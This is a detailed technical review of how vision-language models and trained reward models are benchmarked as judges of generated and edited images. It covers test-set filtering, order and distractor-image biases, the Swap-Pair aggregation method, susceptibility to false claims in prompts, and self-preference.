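Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with people 45% of the time on one test set and 85% of the time on another. Most of the difference comes from how researchers choose the images, collect the labels and count the answers, so an accuracy figure means little without those details.

### Building a test set

For Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues took prompts from existing benchmarks and wrote new ones for tasks those benchmarks lacked, such as edits that combine several images. They then generated responses with 7 to 11 recent models per task.

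Before any person looked at the results, nine vision-language models judged each pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts. The group discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 of the 18) favoured the same image. This filter is cautious because a judge that always picks the first image gives one verdict to each image, so two such judges are enough to keep an obvious pair in the test.

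Three professional annotators then compared each remaining pair without knowing which models had made the images, and rated their preference on a seven-point scale. The group dropped pairs whose ratings were more than four points apart, pairs with an average rating between 3.0 and 4.0, and pairs that most annotators called a tie. It kept about half of the roughly 5,900 pairs, which gave 1,000 each for generation, editing and a third task that mixes text and images.

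Because the results exclude the easy pairs, they understate how often a judge agrees with people on ordinary requests. For example, if a third of all pairs were easy, a judge that agreed with people on 98% of those and 74% of the rest would agree with them on 82% overall.

### Results from late 2025 and since

The table shows preference accuracy for models available in late 2025.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing |
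|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% | 57.1% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | – |
| PickScore | 58.6% | – |
| ImageReward | 54.0% | – |
| CLIPScore | 51.0% | – |

With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks for image models use as their judge, is well behind the leaders. ImageReward is only slightly better than guessing. HPSv3 beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from, by 10 points, but a much stronger general model with no training on preferences beats HPSv3. On edits with a single source image, the trained judge EditReward scored 67.2%, about the same as Qwen3-VL-32B (66.4%) and below GPT-5 (74.3%).

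In August 2026, Kan and colleagues published results for newer models on the same pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.8% on generation and 71.7% on editing, and GPT-5.4 scored 67.5% and 68.5%. The largest change was among open models. Qwen3.5-397B reached 72.7% and 73.7%, about the same as RubricRM, the group's own 9B judge.

The two groups used different prompts, so these results don't show that GPT-5.4 is a worse judge than GPT-5. Qwen3-VL-235B, which both groups tested, scored 4.6 points higher on generation in the later paper. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 74.4% and 74.9%, are identical to those Hu and colleagues reported for Gemini 3 Pro. Kan's group may have copied them from the earlier paper, in which case the figures don't show whether the newer Gemini is any better.

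### How well people agree with each other

Hu and colleagues contrast these results with a human figure of over 90%, the rate at which annotators agreed with each other on the finished test set. That rate was 95.3% for generation and 96.3% for editing.

The filtering partly explains why agreement between people is so high. Suppose three people choose between images at random. All three will agree on a quarter of the pairs, and a researcher who keeps only those pairs will find 100% agreement. The actual annotators looked at the images, and the actual filtering rules were less strict. For example, a pair with ratings of 2, 5 and 6 stays in, because the ratings are only four points apart and average 4.3. But the filtering still removed about half the pairs, including those on which people disagreed most. If agreement on the discarded half were 60%, agreement on all pairs would be about 78%.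 The judges would probably do worse on the discarded pairs too.

The comparison also favours people because the annotators' own votes decided the labels, while the judge's output did not count towards them. Having a fourth person label the finished pairs would give a fairer figure for human agreement.

Even so, the high agreement means that doubtful labels can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro gets a quarter of these pairs wrong.

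Results are very different on ImagenHub, an older collection in which people scored edits one at a time. Wu and colleagues report a human-to-human rank correlation of 41.84 on this set, on a scale where 100 is perfect. GPT-5 (40.85) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (41.62) almost match it. The human figure is low partly because people could only give scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, which hides small differences. But even if they gave finer scores, two people with the same correlation would put only about 64% of randomly chosen pairs in the same order.

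A judge could exceed the human correlation, although Wu's group calls it a practical upper bound. Suppose each person's score is the image's true quality plus independent noise. If two people's scores have a correlation of ρ, a judge that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of √ρ with either person. Here ρ is 0.42, so that judge's correlation would be √0.42 ≈ 0.65. GPT-5 is therefore about as good as one additional human rater on this test and still has plenty of room to improve.

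Neither of the two human figures is a general upper limit for judges. The 95% applies to pairs chosen because people agreed on them, while the 0.42 applies to individual edits, including many on which people disagreed.

### Two images from the same model

More than half of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 contain two images from the same model. Judges are less accurate on these.

| Judge | Generation, same model | Generation, different models | Editing, same model | Editing, different models |
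|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% | 71.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% | 71.7% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% | 66.7% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% | 64.5% | 70.5% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the smaller differences between images from the same model. Judges may also be able to use a shortcut when the images come from different models. If people prefer one model's images 65% of the time, a judge that recognises that model's style and always chooses it will agree with them on 65% of those pairs without checking the prompt. This can't work when both images come from the same model.

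The higher agreement figures apply to ranking image models, which involves comparing images from different models. A developer should expect the lower figures for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, because both compare images from the same model.

If a judge picks the better of two images with probability p, however much they differ in quality, it captures 2p − 1 of the improvement that perfect selection would give over random choice. For Gemini 3 Pro on generation, that share is 59% with p = 0.797 but 41% with p = 0.704, a gap about twice as large as the difference in p. The real shares are probably higher, since judges tend to make mistakes on pairs of similar quality, where choosing the worse image matters less.

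### A test that resembles reinforcement learning

*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (May 2026) builds its test of judges around this problem. It takes editing instructions from Edit-Compass and samples results from six editing models, adding randomness during generation as reinforcement learning does. For tasks that require knowledge or reasoning, on which open models often fail, it uses ten models, including proprietary ones. Three annotators proposed pairs, and the test kept the 2,251 on which five others agreed unanimously.

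Besides instruction following and consistency, the benchmark tests visual quality. The table shows the results for visual quality and for all pairs together.

| Judge | Visual quality | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 57.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.4% | 66.1% |
| EditReward | 63.7% | 56.0%, without consistency |
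| EditScore, from Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 34.5% | 46.5% |

General models lead overall, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is 19 points behind EditReward on visual quality. Training on human preferences may help most on visual quality, because people's choices contain a lot of information about appearance. The evidence is limited, though, because the averages imply that only about 150 of the pairs test visual quality, which gives each visual-quality score a margin of error of about 8 points.

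The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its score. On edits with one source image, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 34% with the instructions written for EditScore and 47% with those written for this benchmark. This difference of about 13 points is larger than the gap between many of the models in the table.

Six months later, *PreserveReward* (2026) described a specialised 27B judge that reaches 84.6% on the consistency pairs, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the original tests. A 9B version reaches 78.9%. These pairs were outside the model's training distribution. If both papers count ties the same way, judges' accuracy on consistency has risen within a year from clearly weak to roughly their level on instruction following.

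### Two benchmarks with the same name

Scores on the two test sets called EditReward-Bench differ widely. GPT-5 gets 75.5% for overall quality on the EditScore benchmark and 37.8% on the EditReward benchmark.

Teams of two experts discussed and ranked edits by 11 models to produce the EditScore benchmark's 3,072 pairs. In a check by Luo and colleagues, one team's rankings matched the majority view of all the experts more than 97% of the time. But discussion removes honest differences of opinion, so the labels are more uniform than the views of people judging the edits individually.

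The EditReward benchmark has 500 groups of edits, and Wu and colleagues favoured groups in which the experts' scores were close. A judge has to order two, three or four edits, and its answer counts only if every pair is in the right order, which means three pairs for three edits and six for four.

| Judge | Two edits | Three edits | Four edits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25.8% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 13.8% |
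| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 38.5% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6% | 39.9% | 12.2% | 38.0% |
| EditReward, from MiMo-VL-7B | 56.5% | 42.7% | 11.5% | 38.4% |

A score near 38% is therefore far better than chance. If a judge were right on 80% of pairs and its mistakes were independent, it would order three edits correctly 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time and four edits 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. In practice the mistakes aren't independent. GPT-5 scores 57.5% on two edits, which would imply 19% on three if they were, but its real score is about twice that. One reason is that a judge that scores each edit separately always ranks them consistently, so getting two of the pairs right often determines the third.

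The top three judges are within a point of each other. That difference is well within sampling noise for a test of this size, so the benchmark can't show which is best.

Random guessing scores 25.8% on two edits instead of 50%, so there must be more than two possible answers, presumably including ties. This complicates comparisons with later papers. Kan and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scores 78.2% on two edits, 21 points above GPT-5, but 12.2% on four edits, slightly below GPT-5. A real improvement should have raised both scores, so the later tests probably treated ties differently. Their figures for EditReward match those its developers published, so RubricRM's 25-point lead over EditReward on two edits may be due in large part to the difference in how ties were counted.

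### Label errors in GenAI-Bench

Two different test sets are called GenAI-Bench. One comes from GenAI Arena, a platform for comparing generative models, and contains about 1,700 preference pairs for text-to-image generation and 919 for editing. The accuracies for RubricRM, UnifiedReward and EditReward were measured on this set. The other contains prompts and images, with human ratings of how well each image matches its prompt. The correlations for VQAScore and DEPICT were measured on that one.

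Kan and colleagues made their verified version of the text-to-image pairs because some of the originals had the wrong images or label. They kept a pair only if all three experts agreed with its original label.

| Judge | Original labels | Verified pairs | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricRM 9B | 74.1% | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 84.8% | 74.4% |
| PickScore | 70.0% | 79.2% | 57.6% |
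| UnifiedReward 9B | 69.2% | 72.8% | 57.9% |
| HPSv2 | 68.8% | 78.1% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 67.5% |

RubricRM's accuracy rose from 74.12% to 84.45% without any change to the judge. Wrong labels would explain this if

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

where a is the judge's accuracy against correct labels and e is the share of labels that are wrong. With a = 0.8445, a measured accuracy of 0.7412 requires e ≈ 0.15, so about one label in seven would have to be wrong. But the same calculation gives 21% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for UnifiedReward, and one set of labels can't have three different error rates. Some of the improvement probably comes from losing difficult pairs. Requiring four opinions to match removes close calls as well as mistakes.

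The group also deleted pairs on which all three experts contradicted the original label, although it could have reversed the label and kept them. Those may include pairs that people easily misjudge at first glance, which would make them a valuable test. With correct labels, these judges' accuracy on the full set is probably between the figures in the two columns.

Surprisingly, PickScore and HPSv2, both from 2023, beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on GenAI-Bench, with the original labels and on the verified pairs. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, they trail both models by at least 10 points. This is probably because GenAI-Bench dates from 2024 and its images resemble those on which PickScore and HPSv2 learned people's preferences, while Multimodal RewardBench 2 has harder prompts and images from newer models. A developer choosing a judge for a current image model should give more weight to the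 newer benchmark.

### When people have no preference

Most of these test sets leave out pairs that people consider equally good, but *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes them. Its benchmark covers nine tasks, including text-to-image generation and editing, and each pair comes with a written criterion for comparing the two results. The paper's own judge averaged 73.68% across the tasks when ties were excluded and 65.36% when it also had to recognise them. Some of that drop comes from having three possible answers instead of two.

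Including ties can also inflate a poor judge's score. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B on edits guided by a reference image. It agreed with people on 39.8% of all pairs, but on only 24.3% of pairs where people had given the two edits different scores. The model often gave both edits the same default score, which counted as correct whenever people had also tied them.

Recognising ties is useful because forcing a judge to choose can add noise to the reward in reinforcement learning. A good test would report accuracy separately for pairs with a clear winner and pairs without one.

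### Does accuracy predict usefulness?

Hu and colleagues tested whether judges that do well on their benchmark also select better images. For each task, a stronger and a weaker model produced eight candidates per prompt, and seven judges each picked a winner by knockout tournament. The group then scored the winners on GenAI-Bench with human ratings for generation and on GEdit-Bench for editing. With GPT-5 as the judge, the image model FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79%.

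For every task and model, the correlation between a judge's accuracy and the score of the images it selected was above 0.8. This is good evidence that a much more accurate judge is also more useful, but it doesn't show whether a small advantage, such as 72% accuracy over 70%, leads a judge to select better images. With only seven judges, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. The judges also varied widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

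The final scores came from automatic metrics, not people. GEdit-Bench normally uses a GPT model to score edits, so a judge used to select edits could do well just by scoring them similarly to that model. Hu's group left GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 out of the seven models because they are often used as evaluators, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Preference accuracy also averages over all pairs, while best-of-N selection depends on finding the top image. In a knockout among eight images, the best one has to win three comparisons. If the judge were right 70.4% of the time in each, the best image would win all three about 35% of the time (0.704³), compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Its later opponents are likely to be good images too, so those comparisons are harder than an average pair.

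How much a judge helps also depends on the image model. When Luo and colleagues used EditScore for best-of-N selection, averaging several scores per edit made the judge more accurate and improved its selections from all three editing models tested. OmniGen2 gained the most and Qwen-Image-Edit the least. Selection can only help if some candidates are clearly better than others, and Luo's group suggests that Qwen-Image-Edit's post-training had left less to gain.

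Accuracy is a weaker guide when the judge supplies rewards for training. In the CrossPairs experiments, two judges with the same accuracy on ImageReward's test set had opposite effects on an image model. Luo's group found a milder difference between the two EditScore judges, which were almost equally accurate, one trained on labels from GPT-4.1 and the other on labels from GPT-5. GPT-4.1 gave the image model trained with the first judge 6.38 out of 10 and the one trained with the second 6.29. GPT-5 gave them 5.83 and 5.77. The differences are small enough to be chance, though the group attributes them to the wider spread of the first judge's scores.

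A judge can also be better at assessing some kinds of edits than others, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. *RewardHarness* (2026) compares its judge with EditReward by using each to train the same small editing model, FLUX.2-klein, with the same method. EditReward improved the model more at adding and replacing objects, while RewardHarness improved it more at adjusting objects, extracting them and changing backgrounds. RewardHarness also raised the model's overall score on ImgEdit-Bench from 3.32 to 3.52 out of 5. A developer who mainly needs better background changes would therefore learn more from a judge's accuracy on those edits than from its average accuracy.

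## What changes a judge's verdict besides the quality of the images?

A judge that prefers edit A to edit B should still prefer A when B comes first. To test this, researchers swap the two images, ask again, and count how often the winner changes. Some judges also change their answer when the same question is repeated exactly, so researchers need to count those changes too.

Huang, Song and Chen (2026) ran both tests on 616 pairs of edits in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*. Swapping the order of the images reversed up to 60.9% of a judge's verdicts, whereas repeating the question reversed between 1.0% and 10.5%. In the table, accuracy means agreement with people's preferences, excluding pairs that the judge called a tie. The last two columns apply a strict rule that accepts a winner only if the judge picks it in both orders.

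| Judge | Same verdict after a swap | Accuracy, one order | Pairs with a winner under the strict rule | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.9% | 88.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.6% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.6% | 87.8% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 35.2% | 49.9% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

The strict rule removes unstable verdicts without correcting them. When asked once, GPT-5.5 picks the right edit in 78% of all pairs and the wrong one in 14%. Under the rule, those figures fall to 72% and 9%. The rule suits a developer who is building a training set and can drop doubtful pairs, but it is a poor fit for best-of-N selection, where a user is waiting for an image. Qwen3.5-Plus must have some other problem, because even its stable verdicts are worse than chance. It may be mixing up which label belongs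 to which image.

Order can also bias a judge toward one position overall. When Wu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash for EditReward, it was right 55.28% of the time when the better edit was on the left and 50.16% when it was on the right. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) found a much larger effect in a small judge, Qwen3-VL 4B, which chose among three or four images in each of three orders. It picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected by chance. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, it chose whichever image came first, so depending on the order, a user would have received an image that people rated 0, 0.5 or 0.83 out of 1.

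The larger Qwen3-VL 8B picked the first image in only 27.3% of calls, yet its choice varied with the order of the images on 43.0% of prompts. A judge can therefore be sensitive to order without favouring any position overall.

### Why asking in both orders helps

Suppose a judge prefers image x to image y by an amount q, and whichever image comes first gets a bonus b. Both amounts are in log-odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. With x first, the log-odds for x are q + b. With y first, they are q − b. The sum is

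(q + b) + (q − b) = 2q,

so the bonus cancels. If q is 0.3 and b is 0.8, the judge gives x a probability of about 75% when x comes first and 38% when it comes second. Counting one vote for each order would give a tie, but the sum of the log-odds is 0.6, which correctly favours x.

The bonus cancels completely only if it is the same in both orders. Asking twice can still help when the bonus differs, because some of the variation averages out. For Seo's 4B judge, a majority vote over the three orders raised the average human rating of the chosen images from 0.770 to 0.795.

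Keeping only the unanimous choices helped this judge much more. On the 40.3% of prompts where it chose the same image in all three orders, its choices beat random selection by 0.141, and on the rest they were slightly worse than random. For the 8B judge, however, even the choices that changed with the order beat random selection by 0.068, so the filter would mostly have discarded good decisions. A developer who replaces the judge has to test the filter again.

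### Adding a worse image

Another weakness of listwise judging is that the choice between two images can depend on the other images in the message. If a judge prefers A to B, adding an image D that is worse than both should not make it choose B. A condition for rational choice from the economist Amartya Sen requires this, though people violate it too.

In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often adding a worse image changes which of the original images a judge chooses. In one example, Qwen3-VL 32B chose image A over B and C, but switched to B when the researchers added an image made for a different prompt. That image scored 1.1 out of 10 when the model judged it alone.

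The main experiment used 300 prompts from HPSv2's test data and the three images that people had ranked highest for each. Up to fifty different worse images were then added, one at a time. Each added image had to score at least a point below both A and B when the judge rated it alone, and lose to both in two-image comparisons, in either order. A set of images counted as sensitive if the winner depended on which image was added.

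Trivial changes also affect judges' verdicts, so the control added fifty copies of a single worse image, with only slight differences in position, brightness and file compression. The table shows the share of sets in which the winner varied. The last column gives the difference when the same judges used Swap-Pair, the group's remedy.

| Judge | Fifty worse images | Fifty near-copies | Difference, in points | Difference with Swap-Pair |
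|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 | 0.3 |
| UnifiedReward 7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 | 0.4 |

The added image almost never won. With Qwen3-VL 32B, it won in 0.1% of trials, so nearly all the changes were between A, B and C.

The differences of 22 to 31 points come from fifty attempts per set, so they don't show how often a single bad image does harm. With Qwen3-VL 8B, adding one worse image changed the choice among A, B and C in 26.8% of sets, but adding a plain grey square changed it in 22.4%. Fifty good images made for other prompts changed the winner about as often as fifty bad ones. Almost any extra image can therefore change a close decision, whatever its quality, and which way it changes depends partly on the image.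 The effect is much weaker when the decision is easy. For Qwen3-VL 32B, the difference fell from 22.4 to 8.8 points when the three original images were the ones people had ranked first, fifth and ninth.

Chang and colleagues found the same weakness when a judge compares groups of images, as in reinforcement learning. They had Qwen3-VL 8B judge 128 groups of eight images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Reordering the images changed the top pick in 62.5% of groups. In 89% of groups, it also flipped the sign of at least one image's GRPO advantage, so training would have pushed the image model in the opposite direction on that image.

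On a separate set with human ratings, when reordering the images changed the judge's pick, the two picks' ratings differed by an average of 0.48 points on a five-point scale. That difference is large given that the best image for a prompt beat a random one by only 0.62 points.

Averaging over image orders doesn't remove the effect of adding an image. When the researchers showed each set in four rotations and averaged the probabilities, the difference fell only from 31.1 to 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL 8B, and it rose from 22.4 to 24.7 for the 32B model. Averaging removes the advantage of a position, but the extra image still has an effect because it is present in every rotation.

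All five judges have open weights, so the researchers could read the probability of each answer. They also tested Claude Opus 5.5, which returns only text, with the added images that had most affected Qwen3-VL 8B. These images changed Claude's choice no more often than the control images did. But a small effect would be hard to detect, because Claude's answers varied in 18.3% of sets when the researchers repeated the same question. The images had also been selected for their effect on a different model. It is still unknown whether closed judges have the same weakness.

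### How Swap-Pair chooses a winner

Swap-Pair never shows the judge more than two images at once. It asks about each pair in both orders and adds the two log-odds to get a margin, m(x, y). If the margin is positive, x beats y. It then chooses a winner in three steps:

1. Remove every covered image, and repeat until none is left. An image is covered if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats.
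2. Count the remaining images' wins against each other, with half a win for a tie.
3. If several images share the highest count, add up each one's margins against the others in the tie, and pick the image with the highest total.

The first step matters when the comparisons form a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 1. Each has one win, so the winner depends on the total margin. A's total is 3 − 1 = 2, and B and C each have −1, so A wins. Now suppose a fourth image, D, beats A but loses to B and C.

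| Image | Beats | Wins without D | Wins with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 1 |
| B | C and D | 1 | 2 |
| C | A and D | 1 | 2 |
| D | A | – | 1 |

If the program only counts wins and uses margins to break ties, B and C now lead with two wins each, and B takes first place because it beats C. The winner has changed from A to B, although the judge's verdicts on A, B and C are the same as before. Swap-Pair prevents this. C beats D and also beats A, the only image D beats, so C covers D. The program removes D, and A wins again.

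Chang and colleagues prove that this always works under one condition. If the margins among the images in a set S stay the same, and an added image d is covered, then

winner(S ∪ {d}) = winner(S).

The proof works because covered images can be removed in any order without changing which images remain. The program can therefore remove d first, which leaves the original set. The condition holds because each message contains only two images, so d can't influence the judge's comparison of any other pair. The theorem doesn't rule out a different result when an added image beats the winner and isn't covered, nor should it, since that image may deserve to win.

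Counting A's loss to D seems to make little difference, although the loss may be evidence against A if the judge's verdicts are noisy, since D lost to both B and C. Only 4.3% of 256 groups of eight images contained a cycle, and in nearly all the others one image beat every rival. Using the cover rule and breaking ties at random recovered 62.4% of the possible gain in quality, compared with 62.7% for counting wins alone. Breaking ties by margin raised the figure to 64.2%, so the improvement came from the margins and not from the cover rule, which makes the choice stable.

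### Selection and training with Swap-Pair

For eight images, Swap-Pair needs 8 × 7 = 56 calls. The next table compares it with other ways of asking the same judge, Qwen3-VL 8B. The "possible gain" is the difference in quality between the best image in a group and a random one. The first gain column measures quality with HPSv2.1, a later version of the scalar score HPSv2, in groups of eight images. The second uses human ratings of nine images per prompt. For image models trained with each method as the reward, the last column shows how often HPSv2.1 scored the trained model's image higher than the original model's.

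| Method | Calls for eight images | Pick changes after reordering | Share of possible gain, HPSv2.1 | Share of possible gain, people | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each image | 8 | 0% | 43.1% | 31.0% | 56.2% |
| One listwise call | 1 | 62.5% | 47.5% | 27.6% | 55.0% |
| Listwise, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 25.0% | 58.0% | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| Pairs in one order | 28 | 48.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% | 62.6% |
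| Pairs in both orders, counting votes | 56 | 15.6% | 56.1% | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 0% | 64.2% | 38.0% | 66.4% |

Swap-Pair selects the best images by both measures. Averaging eight listwise calls is a reasonable alternative that uses a seventh as many calls as Swap-Pair and captures about 60% of its advantage over a single listwise call. Swap-Pair can stop early when one image beats all seven others, since that image must win and 14 calls are enough to confirm it. Stopping early reduces the average from 56 calls to about 24 without changing any selection.

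Training can't use the shortcut because every image in the group needs a reward. Swap-Pair's reward is the share of comparisons an image wins, without the cover rule. Chang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 200 steps, changing only the reward. The Swap-Pair reward led to a win rate of 66.4%, 11.4 points higher than the listwise reward did. Each Swap-Pair step took 81.2 seconds, compared with 43.6 for a listwise step. But even after 600 steps, which took more computing time than the 200 Swap-Pair steps, the listwise model's win rate was only 58.6%.

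HPSv2.1 scores are weak evidence of whether the training improved anything beyond appearance, because HPSv2 is bad at assessing composition. The human evaluation is better evidence. Five raters compared images for 300 new prompts and preferred the Swap-Pair model's image to the listwise model's in 58.6% of judgments. They preferred it to the image from the model trained by counting votes in both orders in 53.1% of judgments (95% interval 49.4% to 56.9%), so people may not notice that difference. Prompt following improved slightly, with GenEval scores rising from 67.0 for the original model to 68.1 with the listwise reward and 69.1 with Swap-Pair.

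When the judge sees each pair in only one order, its bias towards the first image affects the reward. The program always showed the lower-numbered image first, as the training method Pref-GRPO does, and the image shown first won 62.5% of comparisons. The lowest-numbered image in a group was shown first in all seven of its comparisons and the highest-numbered image was always shown second, so their expected rewards were 0.625 and 0.375. The measured averages were 0.625 and 0.376. An image's number is unrelated to its content, so the bias mostly adds noise to training instead of pushing the image model towards a particular fault.

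### Claims about an image and marks on it

Huang, Song and Chen also tested whether scores change with information that should not affect them. When they falsely told judges that earlier reviewers had rated an edit "very highly", all five judges raised all three of their ratings, by 0.21 to 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

False claims had a larger effect on comparisons. When the prompt included the claim that 90% of people preferred the edit that people had actually rejected, agreement with the real human preference fell by 19.2 to 28.6 points, depending on the judge. Developers who include earlier votes or another judge's verdict in the prompt should therefore not treat the answer as independent.

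The results for marks on the image are harder to interpret. An unrelated sticker covering at most 4% of the picture lowered the editing-quality rating by 0.82 to 1.41 points. Huang and colleagues call the sticker harmless because it lies outside the edited region, and human checkers agreed that the requested edit was intact. But a judge of consistency should mark down a sticker that nobody asked for. The researchers acknowledge that separating bias from a fair penalty would require people to rate both versions on the same criteria.

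Increasing colour saturation by 20% had almost no effect on scores or comparisons. This is some evidence that judges don't simply reward vivid colours, at least for changes of that size.

### Culturally specific prompts

Some judges may consistently favour a certain kind of image, regardless of the order in which the images are shown. Seo tested for this with 300 prompts from CulturalFrames, a dataset of culturally specific requests, with 30 for each of ten countries. Each prompt came with three or four images from different image models. People had rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 0 to 1, and marked stereotypes and missing details. The judges didn't receive these ratings or the image models' names.

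The table shows the average rating of the images each method chose. The last column shows the percentage-point change, compared with choosing at random, in the share of annotators who marked a stereotype. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Method | Average rating | Change in stereotype marks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.730 | – |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, one order | 0.770 | +2.3 (0.2 to 4.5) |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, vote over three orders | 0.795 | +0.7 (−1.3 to 2.7) |
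| CLIP similarity | 0.799 | +2.6 (0.6 to 4.6) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, one order | 0.827 | +1.6 (−0.4 to 3.6) |
| Always the best-rated image | 0.929 | – |

The 4B judge chose images that matched the prompt slightly better, but annotators considered them stereotyped more often. The increase is small, from 12.5% to 14.8%, and is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for testing three kinds of error. The 8B judge's result doesn't show that a larger model solves the problem, because its interval includes most of the 4B judge's interval.

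Seo traces most of the increase to one image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The 4B judge chose that model's images for 41.3% of prompts, compared with 27.6% expected by chance, and those images had the highest stereotype ratings. Favouring one model's images was enough to produce this result, even without a preference for stereotypes. Position may also have contributed, because the original order usually put the same image model first and the increase largely disappeared after voting over different orders.

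The study was too small to compare countries. The judge's average improvement over random choice ranged from 0.107 for Canada to −0.018 for India, but each country had only 30 prompts, so the intervals are wide and overlap.

### How a skew reaches the selected images

The same mechanism could affect which people appear in selected images. Suppose an image model is asked for a surgeon and shows a man half the time and a woman half the time, with equal quality. If a judge compares one image of each and picks the man 60% of the time, best-of-2 selection returns a man with probability

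0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55.

The 0.25 is the chance that both candidates are men, and the 0.5 is the chance that one is a man and the other a woman. With eight candidates, the share of men rises above 60% if the judge's scores follow a normal distribution, because a small bonus matters more when the highest of many scores wins. Random mistakes would not shift the share this way.

Preference accuracy may not reveal such a skew, because either choice is acceptable when the two images are equally good. A test has to vary the person while keeping everything else the same. MJ-Bench, a 2024 benchmark for judges, has separate parts on bias and safety, but newer models have replaced the judges it tested, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

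Checking selected images with a second judge may not reveal their faults. In an experiment in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), an 8B vision-language model picked the best of 16 images for each prompt. People and several judges then compared those picks with images from a model trained by reinforcement learning. All three vision-language judges accepted far more of the wrong images among the picks than among the trained model's images, even though one judge came from a different model family and another was four times as large as the 8B model. This is probably because a judge picks wrong images when it can't detect their faults, and other judges often miss the same faults.

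### Images from the judge's own model family

Google and OpenAI both make image models and the vision-language models that often judge them. If a judge favoured images from its own company, leaderboards that use it would be unreliable.

The best evidence that judges favour their own output comes from text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models caption 4,500 photographs and then score all the captions, including their own. To account for judges that give high scores to all captions and for models that write better ones, they standardized the scores first for each judge and then for each caption writer. When the judges were given human-written captions for reference, all 12 models rated their own captions more favourably than the other judges did on average.

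Evidence from other text tasks is more mixed. Of the 20 language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three showed almost no bias.

It is also uncertain whether a model's preference for its own captions would carry over to images. Koyama and colleagues suggest that the preference arises because the model assigns its own wording a high probability. A judge that can read images but not generate them assigns no such probability to a picture. A company might still train its judge and its image model on similar data or preferences, which could lead the judge to favour that model's images.

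None of the available checks on images finds clear favouritism, but each is a small part of a paper on another topic. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generating images from several references, reports separate scores out of 10 from two judges.

| Image model | Company | Score from GPT-5 | Score from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 7.55 | 7.65 |
| GPT-Image-1 | OpenAI | 7.49 | 7.60 |
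| Nano Banana | Google | 7.21 | 7.06 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 7.13 | 6.80 |

Both judges rank the models in the same order. GPT-5 scores OpenAI's two models an average of 0.35 points higher than Google's models, while Google's judge scores them about 0.70 higher. If each judge favoured its own company's models, GPT-5 should have given the larger gap.

*MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced its usual judge, Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.4, and the top three image models were still GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2. This is weaker evidence against favoritism, because a judge could add several points to its own company's models without changing which three lead.

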